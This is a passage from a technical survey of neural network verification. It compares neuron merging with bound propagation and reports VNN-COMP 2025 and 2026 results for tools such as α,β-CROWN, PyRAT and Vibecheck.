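Convolutional layers are harder to merge efficiently. They apply the same filter at every position, and fast software relies on this. Merging neurons at different positions can break this regularity, so the smaller layer may run more slowly than expected for its size. However, merging for one region has worked on convolutional networks in CORA, with large savings.

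Propagation tools support more types of network than merging tools do. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team's list of supported networks includes convolutional networks, recurrent networks, residual networks (in which some layers add their input to their output) and transformers (the architecture behind language models). PyRAT's list is similar and includes the floor function, which rounds down and is discontinuous.

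In either approach, refinement can eventually settle every query about a ReLU network, provided that the solver used on a merged network is complete, but a single step doesn't always tighten the bounds. Bassan and colleagues point out that a reduced network with more neurons can have a looser output range than a smaller one, because the method may remove neurons that the smaller network kept. They fix this by removing only neurons that were already missing from the smaller network, so that the new output range always lies inside the old one. Propagation has a similar problem when DeepPoly's area rule gives different slopes after a split.

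### Does merging make verification scale?

Most of the evidence for merging comes from comparing a verifier with and without it. The table lists the main results, with the queries for different region sizes added together.

| Verifier | Networks | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Collision avoidance, 300 hidden neurons, required behaviour | 35 of 90 solved | 58 of 90 solved |
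| Marabou | The same networks, robustness | 893 of 900 solved | 805 of 900 solved |
| Marabou | MNIST, 512 hidden neurons | 69 of 100 solved | 95 of 100 solved |
| Marabou | CIFAR-10, 600 hidden neurons | 16 of 48 solved | 34 of 48 solved |
| Planet | CIFAR-10, 600 hidden neurons | 1 of 48 solved | 21 of 48 solved |
| CORA | MNIST, convolutional | 4.59 s on average | 0.78 s on average |
| CORA | Collision avoidance, one property | 7.38 s | 4.21 s |

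The first two rows come from the 2019 tests by Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, and the next three from NARv, which also freezes neurons. All five use a complete solver that splits ReLUs into cases. With merging, the solver finished more queries in four of the five rows, but fewer on the robustness queries from 2019. Merging can therefore help a solver finish queries it otherwise would not, but not reliably. These tests don't show how many of the same queries a fast propagation tool would have settled without merging.

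In 2019, even with merging, Marabou left 32 of 90 queries about the collision-avoidance networks unsolved, with a limit of 20 hours per query. VNN-COMP 2025 included 186 queries about the same 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all of them. The first two used a GPU, while nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The two sets of queries are not identical and the hardware is newer, so these results can't be used to calculate a speedup factor. They do suggest that Marabou without merging was a slow baseline by today's standards.

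The last two rows of the table are closer to a direct test, because Ladner and Althoff ran the same zonotope analysis on the full and the reduced network. Merging, used here to supplement propagation rather than replace it, made the analysis about six times faster in one case and less than twice as fast in the other.

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. None of the tests in the table ran a merging tool and a current GPU verifier on the same queries with the same time limit.

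Merging neurons may also help newer verifiers less, because their tighter bounds already reduce the number of case splits they need. The number of splits depends on the unstable ReLUs, so removing a stable ReLU makes each pass through the network faster but saves no splits. Merging unstable ReLUs can save splits, but it also loosens the bounds, which may make further splits necessary.

A tool called ReluSplitter shows how much the form of a network matters by doing the opposite of merging. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but some stable ReLUs become unstable. Suppose a neuron's value x lies in [1, 3]. One could write it as

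x = 2 + max(0, x − 2) − max(0, 2 − x).

Both new ReLUs are unstable, and at x = 2 the triangle relaxation allows the right side to reach 2.5. Li and Nguyen, who proposed the benchmark, use ReluSplitter to make old competition problems harder. Because such rewritings exist, some networks could be made easier to verify without the loss of precision that ordinary merging causes.

### VNN-COMP 2025

The annual VNN-COMP is the main comparison of neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours. In 2025, the regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for, and the extended track had nine.

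The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose a machine type with or without a GPU. Teams could tune their tools for each benchmark, but only before the final problems became public. Besides the points for each problem described earlier, the scoring gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scales the other tools' scores accordingly, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

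Kaulen and colleagues report two sets of results because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Strict scoring accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property when the organisers rerun it, while lenient scoring allows a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the regular-track scores out of 1,600 under strict scoring, and the number of wrong results under both rules.

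| Tool | Core method | Score | Wrong, strict | Wrong, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Search over ReLU phases that learns from conflicts, with abstraction to rule out cases | 1,430.2 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting of inputs and neurons | 987.2 | 2 | 20 |
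| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 55 | 437 |

Some of the wrong results are missing counterexamples rather than false proofs. Lenient scoring hardly changes the ranking, except that NNV and nnenum swap places.

SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the largest and smallest outputs, without over-approximating anything. It reports a property as proven if it finds no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classifier problems, SobolBox reported 795 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 647 counterexamples. At least 362 problems must therefore have received contradictory verdicts, yet the strict rule penalised SobolBox for only 21.

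NNV's result on the CIFAR-100 benchmark also deserves caution. NNV won there under strict scoring, with reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools conflict on at least 19. Under lenient scoring, 19 of NNV's results count as wrong. Besides star sets, NNV can use conformal prediction for large networks, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. This may explain the conflicts, although the report doesn't say which method NNV used on this benchmark.

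None of the seven tool descriptions mentions merging neurons. The omission is most notable for CORA, because its team includes Ladner and Althoff, who developed the region-based merging method. CORA's description lists zonotopes, splitting and a procedure that narrows the input region to the part that might be unsafe, but not network reduction.

The best tools in 2025 got their results from propagation and splitting, but this doesn't show that merging is useless. Teams do not have to describe every component of their tools, and Marabou, the solver used in most merging experiments, did not take part. Short time limits may also disadvantage a method that has to verify several abstract networks in turn.

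### VNN-COMP 2026

The next competition, in Lisbon in July 2026, had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the regular track:

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Problems solved | Proofs | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
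| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
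| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the problems. It also had the best score on all six benchmarks of the extended track. Again, none of the tool descriptions mentions merging neurons.

The newcomers also rely on propagation. Bright combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and ACT combines propagated bounds with splitting and testing. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, offers star sets, zonotopes and boxes. Agate uses boxes and splits the inputs. Its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

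Wehbe and Bak at Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck, which is in second place, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. Its clean record is reassuring, but the competition can only detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample.

The scoring penalizes errors heavily. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers and eight on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, which reduced its score on both to zero. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 1,866 overall and finished ahead of PyRAT.

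The organisers also changed the rule for counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as proof that another tool is wrong. This prevents a tool from being penalised for a correct proof because of a rounding error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't settle cases extremely close to the boundary, because even the reference program has rounding errors.

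In the longer term, they would like to require checkable proofs. They cite work including the two-part proofs that Elboher and colleagues designed for merged networks.

The two years are hard to compare because the problems and hardware choices changed. On an aircraft maintenance benchmark, for example, several tools solved all 62 problems in both years, but found 23 counterexamples in 2025 and 17 in 2026. PyRAT solved 86 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 119 in 2026, but it had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

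### How much propagation can do without splitting

SuperSimple is a basic tool that Kaulen built as a baseline. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, without splitting anything. Its results show how many competition problems need more than a single enclosure of the whole region.

The attack alone did well. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN. But it produced only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. The difference varies widely between benchmarks:

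| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Shifted handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Problems made harder by ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |

Splitting made almost no difference on the malware classifiers. The CIFAR-100 result exaggerates the importance of splitting, because the benchmark excludes all the images that plain CROWN could verify. The collision-avoidance figures are more representative of a hard problem with few inputs, where a single pass proves some properties and splitting proves the rest.

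A merging tool could be tested in the same way, by running it on the problems that SuperSimple leaves unsolved. The results would show whether merging helps once fast propagation has solved the easy cases.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

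α,β-CROWN can't necessarily verify every network of that size. The next table shows how many problems it and PyRAT solved on networks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Image generators | 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Lattice networks | 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
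| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. On the smallest network, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties, and PyRAT's eight solutions were all counterexamples. The stability property has to hold over a wide range of states, so many ReLUs can change phase, and the time limit averaged only 27 seconds. In a large image classifier, by contrast, a small change to an image leaves most ReLUs stable if the network is well behaved on that image.

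How hard a network is to verify also depends on its type. On three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights and activations are mostly 1 or −1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples among 45 problems, but no tool proved any of the properties. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The team that proposed them kept them small and simplified one type of layer because transformers are hard to verify.

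Another benchmark, by Kaulen, tests networks trained to be easy to verify. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 percent of the 60,000 runs timed out. The four CIFAR-10 networks form two pairs, and the wide network in each pair has more neurons per layer.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proven robust | Timed out |
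|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network labels more unchanged images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier proves it robust on fewer images. This may reflect a limit of the verifier rather than the network. If the networks were robust on every image where the verifier timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent, so we can't tell which is more robust.

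For the competition, Kaulen selected ten problems per network, deliberately including many that had taken a long time or timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. The networks are wide and convolutional, and many of their properties remain undecided after propagation and splitting. They would therefore also be a useful test for merging.
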